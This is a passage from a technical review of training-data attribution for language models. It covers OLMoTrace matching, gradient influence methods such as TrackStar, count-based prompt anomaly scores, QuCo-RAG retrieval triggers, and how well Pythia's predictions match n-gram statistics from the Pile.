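The hybrid method uses a neural network to find 100 similar pieces of code, then ranks them by how many very short runs of characters they share with the fragment. Renaming a variable changes only a few of these runs, but it breaks an exact span everywhere the name occurs, leaving short pieces that many programs share. Fragments of seven tokens rarely contained a renamed variable, so OLMoTrace did better on those.

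Renaming is probably only part of the explanation. The test replaced a name only if it was longer than three characters and occurred more than twice, and even then only 20 percent of the time. A fragment with three such names had about an even chance of staying unchanged. OLMoTrace also ends a span at every full stop and line break, and code is full of both. If the test kept that rule, even unaltered code would have been split into pieces. Barmina and colleagues turned the rule off in SimpleTrace for this reason.

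### What matched in a set of moral judgements

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied OLMoTrace's method to 26,382 English answers to moral questions. OLMo 2 32B had to reason step by step, explain its view and decide whether an action was permissible. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86 percent were in the reasoning, 12 percent in the explanation and about 1 percent in the decision. Matches covered about 3 percent of the text for both correct and incorrect judgements. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from its training data instead of reproducing it.

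These figures are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. A decision is only a word or a digit, and the filter favours long or rare spans, so few matches could fall in the decision even if the model had memorised every verdict. The 3 percent also depends on the settings. The program kept at most one span for every 20 tokens, so the figure does not estimate how much of the text occurs in the corpus.

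Many of the matches had little to do with morality. Some repeated the wording of the prompt, and others were labels from the answer format, such as "Step 1:". For the English answers, the most frequent sources included a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making, a debate about utilitarianism and a pastor's blog. For the Chinese answers, they included several essay-writing services and an article about the design of a restaurant, which matched 585 times. A match with an ethics page is the same kind of evidence about what shaped the model's moral views as a match with the restaurant article, and it seems more convincing only because of the page's subject. Farid and colleagues caution that a match does not establish that a document caused a judgement.

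### From a match to a cause

A user who sees a highlighted passage beside a training document might reason as follows:

1. The passage occurs in the corpus.
2. It is too long to recur by chance.
3. The model trained on the document that contains it.
4. The model therefore wrote the passage because of that document.

An exact search easily settles whether the passage occurs in the corpus, provided the user searches for the whole passage and not just the pieces that OLMoTrace merged.

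It is harder to say how long a passage must be to rule out chance. A naive calculation multiplies the token frequencies by the size of the corpus. If ten tokens each make up a thousandth of a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens, the expected number of copies is

$$4.6 \times 10^{12} \times (10^{-3})^{10} \approx 5 \times 10^{-18}$$

A ten-token match does not prove copying, because words do not follow each other at random. Merrill and colleagues found ten-token strings from the Pile even in human writing newer than the Pile. Barmina and colleagues used prompts that did not occur in full in the training data, but these still contained matches averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens, with a maximum of 49.

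The customary minimum of fifty tokens is therefore sensible for ordinary prose, but predictable text can match at any length. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo 2 solved a competition problem and wrote out the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10:

$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!} = 210$$

OLMoTrace found the same line in the post-training data. The model may have learned it there, but anyone who applies the formula would write the same line. An output and a training document can also share a long passage because both quote a third text, such as the Bible or a software licence, or because the user typed the passage into the prompt.

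If a document is in an open model's pretraining data, it is usually safe to assume that the model trained on it. This is less safe for mid-training text, because the developers used only a sample of it. For a closed model traced through a public corpus, it is only a guess. Training on a document can also have little lasting effect. In Banaei and colleagues' study, most of the effect of the early documents had faded by the end of mid-training.

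To say that the model wrote the passage *because of* the document is to make a claim about what would have happened without it. The test, as with counterfactual memorisation, is to compare the model with one trained on the same data minus that document. The passage's probability may hardly differ between the two models, even if the passage is long, occurs in the corpus and was in a document the model trained on. The long matches in Olmo 3's output typically began with widely copied text, so deleting one copy would leave the others. Even deleting every exact copy may make little difference, because a model can learn the wording from near-copies, as the deletion experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed.

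The limit of 10 documents per span can also exclude the source document. In 3 of Barmina and colleagues' 360 test searches, the results omitted the document they had taken the text from because too many others contained the same text. If the displayed documents are selected at random, their appearance in the results is no reason to single them out.

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents OLMoTrace retrieves "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output, or as evidence or citations for it. They also justify the method by the heuristic that training examples with matching text are likely to be influential. This heuristic may hold on average and still be wrong about any particular document.

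A match comes closest to showing which document caused an output when the passage is long and unpredictable, occurs only once in the corpus and has no near-copies. The model is then unlikely to have learned the wording anywhere else. In other cases, an auditor needs evidence about how the document affected the model.

### Estimating influence from gradients

Measuring a document's effect directly would require retraining the model without it. Repeating that for billions of documents is impractical, so researchers use training-data attribution to estimate the effect, usually from gradients.

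When a model trains on a document *d*, the training program moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on *d*. If the step has size η (the Greek letter eta), the loss on an output *y* changes by approximately

$$\Delta L(y) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L(y) \cdot \nabla L(d)$$

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, training on *d* makes *y* more probable.

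If a model has only two weights and the output's gradient is (4, 3), a document with the gradient (3, 4) gives a sum of 12 + 12 = 24, so a training step of 0.01 on that document lowers the loss on the output by about 0.24. A document with the gradient (−4, 3) gives −16 + 9 = −7, so the same step raises the loss by about 0.07.

A very long document might have the gradient (30, −20). Its sum is 120 − 60 = 60, the highest of the three, although its direction is very different from the output's. Such documents would appear near the top of the list for almost any output. Many methods therefore divide the sum by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives their cosine similarity. The document with the gradient (3, 4) then scores 0.96, and the long one scores 0.33.

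Influence functions, a more elaborate version, also correct for how the gradients change as the weights change. The exact correction needs a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it for large models.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method that can search an entire pretraining corpus. TrackStar scales down gradient components that are usually large, compresses each document's gradient to 65,536 numbers and reduces the components common to all questions of the same type. It then compares the resulting vectors by cosine similarity. The paper applies TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training corpus, C4.

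TrackStar's compressed gradients for 160 billion tokens took up 87 terabytes. At infini-gram's seven bytes per token, a suffix array for the same tokens would need about 1.1 terabytes. The array would work for any model trained on C4, while the gradients apply only to the model that produced them.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the model

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located. They first measured how highly each method ranked a text that states the fact, again by mean reciprocal rank. They then took the finished model, trained it for one more step on a retrieved text and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table gives the average increase for the ten highest-ranked texts:

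| Texts searched | Method | Rank of a text that states the fact | Increase in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| All of C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| All of C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11% |

BM25, which matches texts only by shared words, was better at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar found had more than twice as much effect on the model as BM25's. They even had more effect than the Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact, which raised the probability by 0.52 percent.

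Some of TrackStar's top results make sense as indirect evidence. For the question of where the Ethiopian Alemayehu Shumye died, the top result was a biography of a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Training on such a text could lead the model to associate the name with Ethiopia, and so with Addis Ababa. For the native language of a Dutch writer, the top result mentioned only that he was born in Amsterdam. Other top results look like errors, such as a page about a comics podcast for the question of which city Cadillac was founded in.

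The one-step test starts from the finished model, which may already have learned a fact from the sentences that state it. Training on those sentences again would then change little, even if they first taught the model the fact. Chang and colleagues suspect this happened with the most common facts. The test also probably favours TrackStar, which computes its gradients from the same finished model. The experiment shows convincingly that shared wording is a poor guide to what would change the model now, but it is weaker evidence about what originally taught the model a fact.

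The gap may narrow in better models. TrackStar ranked fact-stating texts higher as the models grew and trained for longer.

Other comparisons also suggest that word matching can't replace gradients, though it takes less compute. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information ranked the training examples in moderately similar ways, while those that used different kinds agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task. There was no correct ranking to check against, so the comparison does not show which ranking is closest to the truth.

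The two approaches can also be combined. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, asked models a question and then asked for the probability that the answer was right. They used a word search of the training data to find ten documents similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a probability. They then used gradients to estimate which group influenced the stated confidence more.

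Documents about the question had the higher score in about 59 percent of comparisons for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model, but in only 44 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model's stated confidence therefore seems to depend more on how people write about confidence than on text about the subject. Xia and colleagues draw conclusions only from totals like these, because individual gradient scores are noisy and sometimes poorly predict the effect of retraining. Their method also misses any influential document that the word search did not find.

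### Checking an attribution by unlearning

Averaging over many documents makes gradient scores more reliable. If the errors are independent, the average of 10,000 scores has a hundredth of the random error of a single score. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used such averages to find out which kinds of text help Olmo 3 7B with social reasoning. They sorted web pages and other documents by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 categories, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, 5.7 million in all.

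TrackStar estimated each document's influence on four sets of test questions, and the scores were then averaged within each category. SocialIQA tests social common sense, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two sets of MMLU questions test knowledge, one of the social sciences and the other of science and mathematics. The kinds of text that were influential for social questions were clearly different from those for scientific questions, and the difference was larger for reasoning than for knowledge. Literature was one of the topics with a high score for SocialIQA.

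Matlin and colleagues then tested these estimates by unlearning, or training a model further to make it forget chosen text while keeping its other abilities. If literature supports social reasoning, a model that forgets literature should do worse on SocialIQA. Forgetting the high-scoring material lowered performance on the matching test more than forgetting random documents from the same category. The random documents served as a control, because any unlearning can damage a model.

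This is better evidence of a cause than a text match or a gradient score, because the researchers changed the model and observed the result. Matlin and colleagues still call it only partial validation. Making a trained model forget a text is not the same as never training it on that text, and the procedure may damage abilities that the text did not teach. They also computed the documents' gradients on the base model and the questions' gradients on the chat model, which adds another approximation.

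The 576 categories leave out code, mathematics collections, arXiv papers and Wikipedia, which make up about 13 percent of the documents, so the comparison is missing some of the text most likely to support scientific reasoning. The categories also differ greatly in size. A high average means a typical document in that category helps, but a much larger category with a lower average may have contributed more in total.

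Before computing the scores, the researchers removed duplicate documents, including the extra copies that Olmo 3's developers had added to give good text more weight. The averages therefore don't reflect how often the model trained on each text. A corpus count could supply part of that information, but the unlearning test would still apply to groups of documents, not to the individual pages a user sees beside an answer.

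## Unusual inputs

Novelty scores and tracing both start from text that a model has written. An auditor can also check a prompt for unfamiliar material before the model answers. Input anomaly is the degree to which a prompt differs from the model's training text. A count-based anomaly score estimates this from how often the prompt's n-grams occur in the pretraining corpus.

People often ask models new questions, and models answer many of them correctly. A score for how unusual a prompt is helps an auditor only if it also predicts something the auditor cares about, such as a wrong answer. So far, researchers have found a real but weak link.

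### Turning counts into a score

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, use the log-average n-gram count:

$$\text{score} = \log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c(g_i)\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of n-grams in the prompt and $c(g_i)$ is the count of the *i*-th one. A low score means the prompt is unusual.

The weakness of this formula is that one very common phrase can hide everything else. Suppose prompt A has four n-grams with counts of 0, 0, 0 and 1,000,000, and prompt B has four with counts of 100 each. The average is 250,000 for A and 100 for B, so A looks far more familiar, although three-quarters of its n-grams never occur in the corpus. Other ways of combining the same counts reverse the order:

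| Score | Prompt A | Prompt B | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the average count | 12.4 | 4.6 | A |
| Average of log(1 + count) | 3.5 | 4.6 | B |
| Minimum count | 0 | 100 | B |
| Share of n-grams unseen | 75% | 0% | B |

Averaging the logarithms limits the influence of a single phrase. The fourth n-gram in prompt A would need more than about 100 million occurrences to put A ahead again. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the auditor has to add a constant to each count, and the score depends on that constant. Adding 10⁻⁸ instead of 1 changes A's score from 3.5 to −10.4. The log-average formula is also undefined when every count is zero.

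The minimum count is useful for finding one unfamiliar name or term. With longer n-grams it is almost useless, because most prompts contain at least one that is missing from the corpus. The share of unseen n-grams is the novelty measure from the study of outputs, applied to a prompt. It is easy to interpret, but it doesn't distinguish a phrase that appears once in the corpus from one that appears a million times.

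### Familiar, predictable, easy and true

Researchers who lack the training data often measure how unusual a prompt is by its perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. An average loss of 2 nats gives a perplexity of 7.4. Perplexity measures how badly a particular model predicts the prompt, while a count score is the same for every model trained on the corpus. The two can disagree, for example when a prompt repeats a random password ten times. The corpus probably has no n-gram containing the password, but a capable model can predict every copy after the first, so the perplexity is low.

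Neither measure is a good guide to difficulty. Haller and colleagues list the count score, perplexity and accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the 57 topics in MMLU. Some topics combine them in unexpected ways:

| Topic | Log-average count | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 12.7 | 10.1 | 42% |
| Professional medicine | 10.2 | 5.0 | 79% |
| College mathematics | 6.8 | 6.5 | 33% |
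| Marketing | 6.2 | 15.4 | 90% |
| World religions | 4.9 | 15.8 | 84% |

Global facts has the highest count score of any topic, but Llama answered fewer than half of its questions correctly. College mathematics and marketing have similar count scores but very different accuracies. The counts come from the training text of Ai2's models, so they only approximate what Llama saw in training.

Rare wording can make a prompt harder, but its effect is difficult to separate from that of awkward writing. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini reword school mathematics problems in common and uncommon words, and kept the versions that three annotators agreed had the same meaning. They scored each version by the geometric mean of its word frequencies. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5 percent of the problems in common words and 63.6 percent in uncommon ones. But they told GPT-4o mini to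 use "more common, simpler words" for one version and "less common, more complex words" for the other, so frequency and simplicity changed together. They also took the frequencies from a general word list instead of training data.

People have trouble with rare wording too. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) describes a grammar test that replaces common words with rare ones. In a check on sentence types where models had done worse, the share of cases in which people chose the grammatical sentence fell from 97.7 to 87.7 percent, and the share with no decision doubled. The paper treats this as a check on the quality of the sentences, since the rare words may have made some of them odd or ambiguous. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that rewording prompts improved performance even after controlling for their closeness to training data, so familiarity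 is not the only reason wording matters.

A familiar statement can also be false. The claim that people use only ten percent of their brains is a common misconception, so a large web corpus probably contains many copies of it. An exact count will include copies on pages that debunk it. An anomaly screen would not flag the claim, although a model might well repeat it.

A low-count alarm cannot detect errors that come from a strong association. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how a frequent pairing in the training data can lead a model to choose the wrong one of two candidate answers, even when a detail in the prompt rules it out. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) likewise focuses on the relative strength of competing associations instead of "raw rarity alone". To look for this kind of error, an auditor would have to count the competing answers alongside the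 terms in the question.

### Reworded facts and internal signals of truth

Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. Haller and colleagues tested whether this separation holds when the statements look less like training text. They used four datasets, including True-False, a set of simple claims about subjects such as cities and animals.

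The researchers used automatic tools to add one to five typos to some versions of the statements and a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters to others. They also used the tools to negate statements, translate them into French and Spanish, and rearrange them in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have." They trained a new probe for each version, so a weaker result could not be due to training the probe only on clean text. They used two kinds of probe and a third method, which compares the probabilities of the model's two possible answers when it is asked whether a statement is correct.

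On the original True-False statements, all three methods separated true from false almost perfectly for Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as the average perplexity of the altered versions rose, with regression slopes of −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes and −0.64 for the direct question. Across models, the more complex probe's slope ranged from −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B to −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B.

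These slopes show the direction of the effect better than its size. The paper calls them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor must lie between −1 and 1, and one reported value is −5.30. The decline was also less general than the paper's conclusion suggests. For the smaller Gemma model, no slope differed clearly from zero on any of the four datasets. A flat slope can mean that the signal is robust, or that the probe worked poorly from the start.

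Most of these results rely on perplexity because most of the models' training data is private. To check this measure, Haller and colleagues used infini-gram to count the 6-grams in every version of True-False, and compared the counts with results for OLMo 7B Instruct. The paper names OLMo 2's data as the reference in one place, but the reported comparison uses Dolma, the corpus for the first OLMo models. Log-average count and perplexity had a correlation of −0.69, so they share about half of their variation.

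The truth signal also weakened as counts fell, with slopes of 0.36 for the direct question and 0.91 for the more complex probe. The slopes are positive because a high count means familiar text. The paper concludes that the decline is more pronounced when measured by counts, but it compares OLMo's count slopes with Llama's perplexity slopes. OLMo's own perplexity slopes were −0.54 and −1.37, both larger in magnitude than the corresponding count slopes. The count results therefore support the main finding but don't show that counts are the more sensitive measure.

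Counts of 6-grams are a coarse measure of small changes. A statement of ten tokens has only five 6-grams, and all five include the fifth and sixth tokens. A typo in either of those two can reduce every count to zero, and further typos then don't change the score.

It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from unfamiliarity itself. Inserting a punctuation mark every five characters makes a sentence unusual, but it also obscures the words. Translation hardly changed perplexity but sharply weakened the signal. Negation reversed the truth of every statement without raising perplexity or weakening the probes. MMLU topics with lower perplexity were not consistently more robust, and the signal declined about as fast for questions Llama had answered correctly as for the whole set.

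### What counts add to a model's own probabilities

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether corpus counts can predict hallucinations, by which they mean wrong answers. They indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama, leaving out the books, and questioned two RedPajama-INCITE models trained on that corpus. The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which require facts from memory, and from CoQA, which supplies a passage that contains the answer.

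For each question, they averaged the counts of its n-grams, from one to five tokens long, and the counts of key phrases GPT-4o picked out. For each answer, they counted its single tokens, its token pairs and the whole answer. They also tried the average log-probability of the question or answer under an ordinary n-gram model.

Counts from the prompt predicted whether an answer to TriviaQA or NQ-Open was right with an AUC of only about 0.6, and they had no measurable predictive value for CoQA. The model's average log-probability for its own answer was a better predictor on all three datasets. Counts of the answer were harder to interpret because very frequent answers were often stock phrases and often wrong.

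Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows their accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent. The decision trees apply up to three yes-or-no tests in a row:

| Question set | Threshold on the answer's probability | Tree, same information | Tree with counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| NQ-Open | 64.2 | 58.8 | 72.7 |
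| CoQA | 69.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 |

The 14-point gain on NQ-Open falls to 8.5 points when measured against a simple threshold, which beat the tree that lacked counts. The classifier with counts also received the log-probability of the prompt, so counts may not account for the whole gain. All the NQ-Open accuracies are multiples of 1/165, which suggests that each of the five test sets had only 33 questions. With a more lenient definition of a right answer, which left more questions to test, the same kind of tree gained 11 points.

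Some of the benefit came from catching a formatting fault. One branch of a tree isolated 57 wrong answers, and in every example the paper prints from that branch, the model had written only the "Q:" that introduces a question. Detecting this fault is useful for checking outputs but not for screening prompts alone, for which the relevant result is the AUC of about 0.6.

The same study shows why an auditor should not treat unseen phrases as alarming. RedPajama lacked 44.4 percent of the 5-grams in NQ-Open's questions, 32.0 percent of those in TriviaQA's and 24.8 percent of those in CoQA's. Many of the missing strings were plain, such as "asked king to send him".

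A rule that flags any prompt with an unseen 5-gram would therefore flag nearly every prompt. A question of 12 tokens has eight 5-grams. If each had an independent 44.4 percent chance of being unseen, 99 percent of such questions would contain at least one. The true share is lower because unseen n-grams overlap and tend to occur together, but the rule would still be useless. A rule based on 2-grams would hardly ever flag a question, since only 0.06 percent of the 2-grams in NQ-Open were unseen.

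### Deciding when to look something up

Names are more promising than arbitrary phrases, because a model may have learned little about a person or film that rarely appears in its training text. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to determine when a model should search for documents before continuing its answer. Searching for every question takes time and can bring in irrelevant text.

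QuCo-RAG makes two checks against OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. Before the model answers, a program picks out the names and other entities in the question and averages their counts. If the average is below 1,000, the program searches Wikipedia and adds the results to the prompt. As the model writes, the program extracts the claims in each sentence and counts how often the two entities in a claim occur within 1,000 tokens of each other. If they never do, the program searches again and the model rewrites the sentence.

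One test question asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. Without a search, OLMo 2 named the wrong director. The film's title was rare enough to trigger a search, after which the model correctly named Xawery Żuławski but called his mother Anna Żuławski. Those two names never occurred together in the corpus, so the program searched again and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

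OLMo 2 7B answered 20.1 percent of 1,000 such multi-step questions correctly without search and 23.7 percent with one search per question. The best competing method, which monitors the model's internal uncertainty, reached 25.3 percent, and QuCo-RAG reached 32.7 percent. QuCo-RAG's accuracy fell to 30.2 percent without the check on the question and to 27.6 percent without the check on the answer.

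It is uncertain how much the first check gains from selecting rare entities. Raising its threshold from 1,000 to 10 million, which would flag almost every question, changed accuracy by no more than half a point. However, using the first check alone was 3.9 points more accurate than searching for every question, and it required fewer searches. The minimum, average and maximum flagged 84, 75 and 72 percent of the questions respectively, but their accuracies were within half a point of each other.

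The second check detected only about half of the false sentences that the researchers examined in wrong answers. In most of the missed cases, the two entities occurred together in the corpus, but the model had stated the wrong relation between them. Requiring the corpus to contain the whole claim as an exact phrase raised detection to 77 to 81 percent but required 39 to 51 percent more searches. Many true claims would also fail that test, since most exact sentences have a count of zero. Without this requirement, the check can still fail on true claims, for instance if the corpus has "New York City" where the model wrote "NYC". Infini-gram's sampling of very common terms can also produce false zeros.

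The method also helped models with private training data. Using OLMo 2's corpus as a proxy, GPT-5-chat improved from 50.1 to 59.7 percent on the same questions. It is plausible that a proxy would work even though corpora agree poorly on individual sentences, because the program only has to separate rare entities from common ones.

Newly coined words are another case where outside information can help. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 models to judge whether prompts were safe. On 194 English prompts that referred to slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the new term raised the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.06 on average. Irrelevant explanations made little difference. An older corpus would contain few or no uses of a new word, so the minimum count could flag new words but not old words with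 new meanings.

In other tasks, rarity hardly matters. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 assigned standard codes to terms in hospital notes. When the models had no database to search, 11 to 19 percent of their codes did not exist. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of invented codes was only −0.04, and rare abbreviations and misspellings led to no more invented codes than common wording. The frequencies came from 100,000 hospital notes, so they are a proxy for frequencies in the training data. A model may also have read about a common illness thousands of times but rarely seen its code.

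### A rare name in a stock question

A rare name can make a familiar prompt look unusual without changing the task. For example, a school mathematics problem of 20 tokens has 16 5-grams, which might each occur 1,000 times in the corpus. Replacing a common one-token first name in the middle with a rare three-token one gives the problem 18 5-grams, seven of which include part of the name. If those seven never occur, the share of unseen 5-grams rises from 0 to 39 percent, close to the average for NQ-Open, and the minimum count falls to zero. The log of the average count falls only from 6.9 to 6.4.

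The arithmetic is the same in both versions, so a model that can solve the problem should not need to recognise the name. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) reports that accuracy on such problems varied noticeably when only the names changed, and more when the numbers did. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models on 100 original problems and 5,000 versions with new names and numbers. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, and the larger numbers in the new versions explained half of those cases. Neither result isolates the effect of a rare name, but the second suggests that new names do little to reduce most models' accuracy.

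A name may still affect a model in ways that its count doesn't reveal. Many tokenizers store "Emily" as one token but split "Emilee" into two. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, compared 200 pairs of names with similar frequency, length and demographic associations, where one name was stored whole and the other was split. Inside the models, the probabilities of words such as "excellent" differed systematically between the two groups in settings like hiring and lending. The frequencies came from Florida voter records, so the paired names may have differed in how often they appeared in the training data.

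A rare name matters much more when the question is about its owner than when it appears in, say, a problem about adding up invoices. A count of zero is irrelevant to the arithmetic, but it is good evidence that the model has nothing to recall about the owner under that spelling. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) describes a study that used infini-gram to check that invented companies and other entities were unfamiliar to Pythia. In samples of 1,000 entities for each type of fact, half of them real, the invented ones rarely occurred in the Pile.

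### How many false alarms to expect

Nobody appears to have measured how often a count-based screen flags prompts that a model would have answered correctly. Min and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for one case. They report how many questions fell into each range of average entity count, and what share of them OLMo 2 7B answered correctly without a search. From these figures one can work out what different thresholds would have flagged:

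| Flag questions with an average entity count of | Correctly answered questions flagged | Wrongly answered questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 18% | 33% |
| 50 or less | 26% | 45% |
| 1,000 or less | 69% | 77% |

At QuCo-RAG's threshold of 1,000, the screen barely distinguishes the two groups. Over all thresholds the AUC is about 0.60, the same as Zhang and colleagues found for prompt counts with different questions, models and corpora. In QuCo-RAG, a false alarm only triggers an unnecessary search. It would do more harm if the program responded by refusing to answer or sending the question to a person.

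OLMo 2 answered 80 percent of these questions wrongly, so most flags were bound to be correct. With a more reliable model, a much larger share of flags would be false. If a model answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a threshold of 10 flagged the same shares of right and wrong answers as in the table, it would flag about 33 of the 100 wrong answers and 163 of the 900 right ones. Five out of six flags would then be false.

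An auditor can set the false-alarm rate by scoring a sample of questions that the model answers correctly and choosing a threshold that flags only 5 percent of them. The sample has to resemble the prompts under study in length and subject, since both affect the counts. If the AUC is 0.6 and the scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal variance, that threshold would catch only about 10 percent of the questions the model gets wrong.

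## How far corpus statistics predict a model's output

A prompt's n-gram counts only weakly predict whether a model will answer it correctly. They should predict the model's next-token probabilities better, because pretraining pushes those probabilities towards the frequencies in the corpus.

### Why counts should predict anything

Suppose "the old dog" occurs ten times in a corpus, and the next word is "sat" six times, "ran" three times and "slept" once. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.90 nats over the ten occurrences, compared with 1.05 for a model that gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. For any context in the corpus, the lowest average loss comes from giving each next word a probability equal to its observed share.

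Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, calls these shares the empirical next-token distribution. They equal the ∞-gram probabilities when the corpus contains the whole context.

No useful model reaches this minimum everywhere. Most long contexts occur only once, so a model at the minimum would assign probability 1 to whatever token came next and reproduce its training text. How close real models come must therefore be measured.

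The usual measure is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities *p* and the corpus's shares *q*, where *t* runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary:

$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t |p_t - q_t|$$

In the example, the second model gives "sat" 0.2 too much probability and "ran" 0.2 too little, so its distance from the corpus is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. This is how much probability would have to move between words to make the two distributions match. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no likely token in common.

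### Pythia compared with the Pile

Izzo measured this distance for Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and used infini-gram to get the counts from the Pile. Izzo grouped contexts by length, from 1 to 64 tokens, and by count, from under ten to over a million, then drew similar numbers from each group where enough existed, for a total of 83,963 contexts. A random sample of training contexts would have been of little use. Pythia's contexts can be up to 2,048 tokens long, and strings of 20 tokens or more rarely recur, so about 99 percent of the sample would have had a single known continuation.

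For 20 percent of them, the distance was at most 0.0056, which is practically perfect agreement. This doesn't mean that the Pile determines a fifth of everything Pythia predicts, because the sample contains far more frequent contexts than ordinary text does. The rest of the sample ranged up to complete disagreement. The table compares the two extremes for the 12-billion-parameter model:

| | Closest tenth | Whole sample | Furthest tenth |
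|---|---|---|---|
| Median count in the Pile | 22,009 | 3,573 | 2 |
| Average length in tokens | 32 | 15 | 16 |
| Median entropy in the Pile (nats) | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Median entropy in the model (nats) | 0.00 | 2.51 | 4.52 |

Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token. It is 0 when one token is certain, and 4.52 nats corresponds to a choice among about 90 equally likely tokens.

The closest matches were mostly templates and code with one possible continuation, such as a piece of markup that occurs 6.4 million times. Many of the worst matches came from contexts that occur once or twice. The Pile contains "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" only once, so the count gives the word that follows it a probability of 1, while Pythia spreads its probability over hundreds of words. Pythia's prediction is more sensible, and the disagreement in such cases comes mainly from the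 count, which is a poor estimate of how people would continue the sentence.

Some contexts with more than 10,000 occurrences also had large distances, which are harder to explain. These contexts tended to have many possible continuations. Among frequent contexts, the rank correlation between entropy in the Pile and distance was 0.81. One example is a line of Java code that ends just before a variable name. It occurs 14,151 times, and its distance was 0.79. Its entropy corresponds to about 300 equally likely continuations. With that many continuations, 14,151 independent occurrences would give a sampling error of only about 0.06. Copied files would raise the error, but probably not to 0.79.

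Among the frequent contexts with high entropy, distance tended to fall as context length increased, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Izzo suggests that a longer input lets the network express a wider range of distributions.

### Possible causes of the disagreement

Developers cut Pythia's training text into chunks, and the model always predicts from the start of a chunk, so its loss is lowest when it matches only the contexts that begin a chunk. Izzo expected counts of these contexts to fit the model's output better than counts from the whole corpus, but they fitted worse. One reason is that they use about one two-thousandth of the data. The other is that Pythia had learned to treat text the same way wherever it falls in a chunk, since counts taken one token or 1,024 tokens into each chunk fitted equally well. Position mattered when Izzo trained a model for 1,000 steps on only two batches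 of text, so the test could have detected such an effect. The Pythia result helps auditors, because an ordinary index ignores where chunks begin.

Another possible cause of the mismatch was the model's last layer, which computes the scores of all tokens from a much shorter list of numbers (2,560 in the model with 2.8 billion parameters). This limits the distributions that the model can produce. Izzo fitted numbers of the same kind directly to the Pile's distributions, without the rest of the network, and matched them much more closely than any Pythia model did. The limit therefore does not seem to explain the mismatch. However, the fit covered only the sample, whereas Pythia made about 300 billion predictions in training.

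Randomness in training explains part of the gap between small models and the Pile. Two 70-million-parameter models trained with different random seeds differed from each other, on average, more than they differed from the Pile. For the two larger models tested, the difference between seeds was smaller than the difference from the Pile. Agreement with the Pile generally improved with model size and training, but the trend is unreliable at the largest sizes because of a mistake in setting up the two largest Pythia models.

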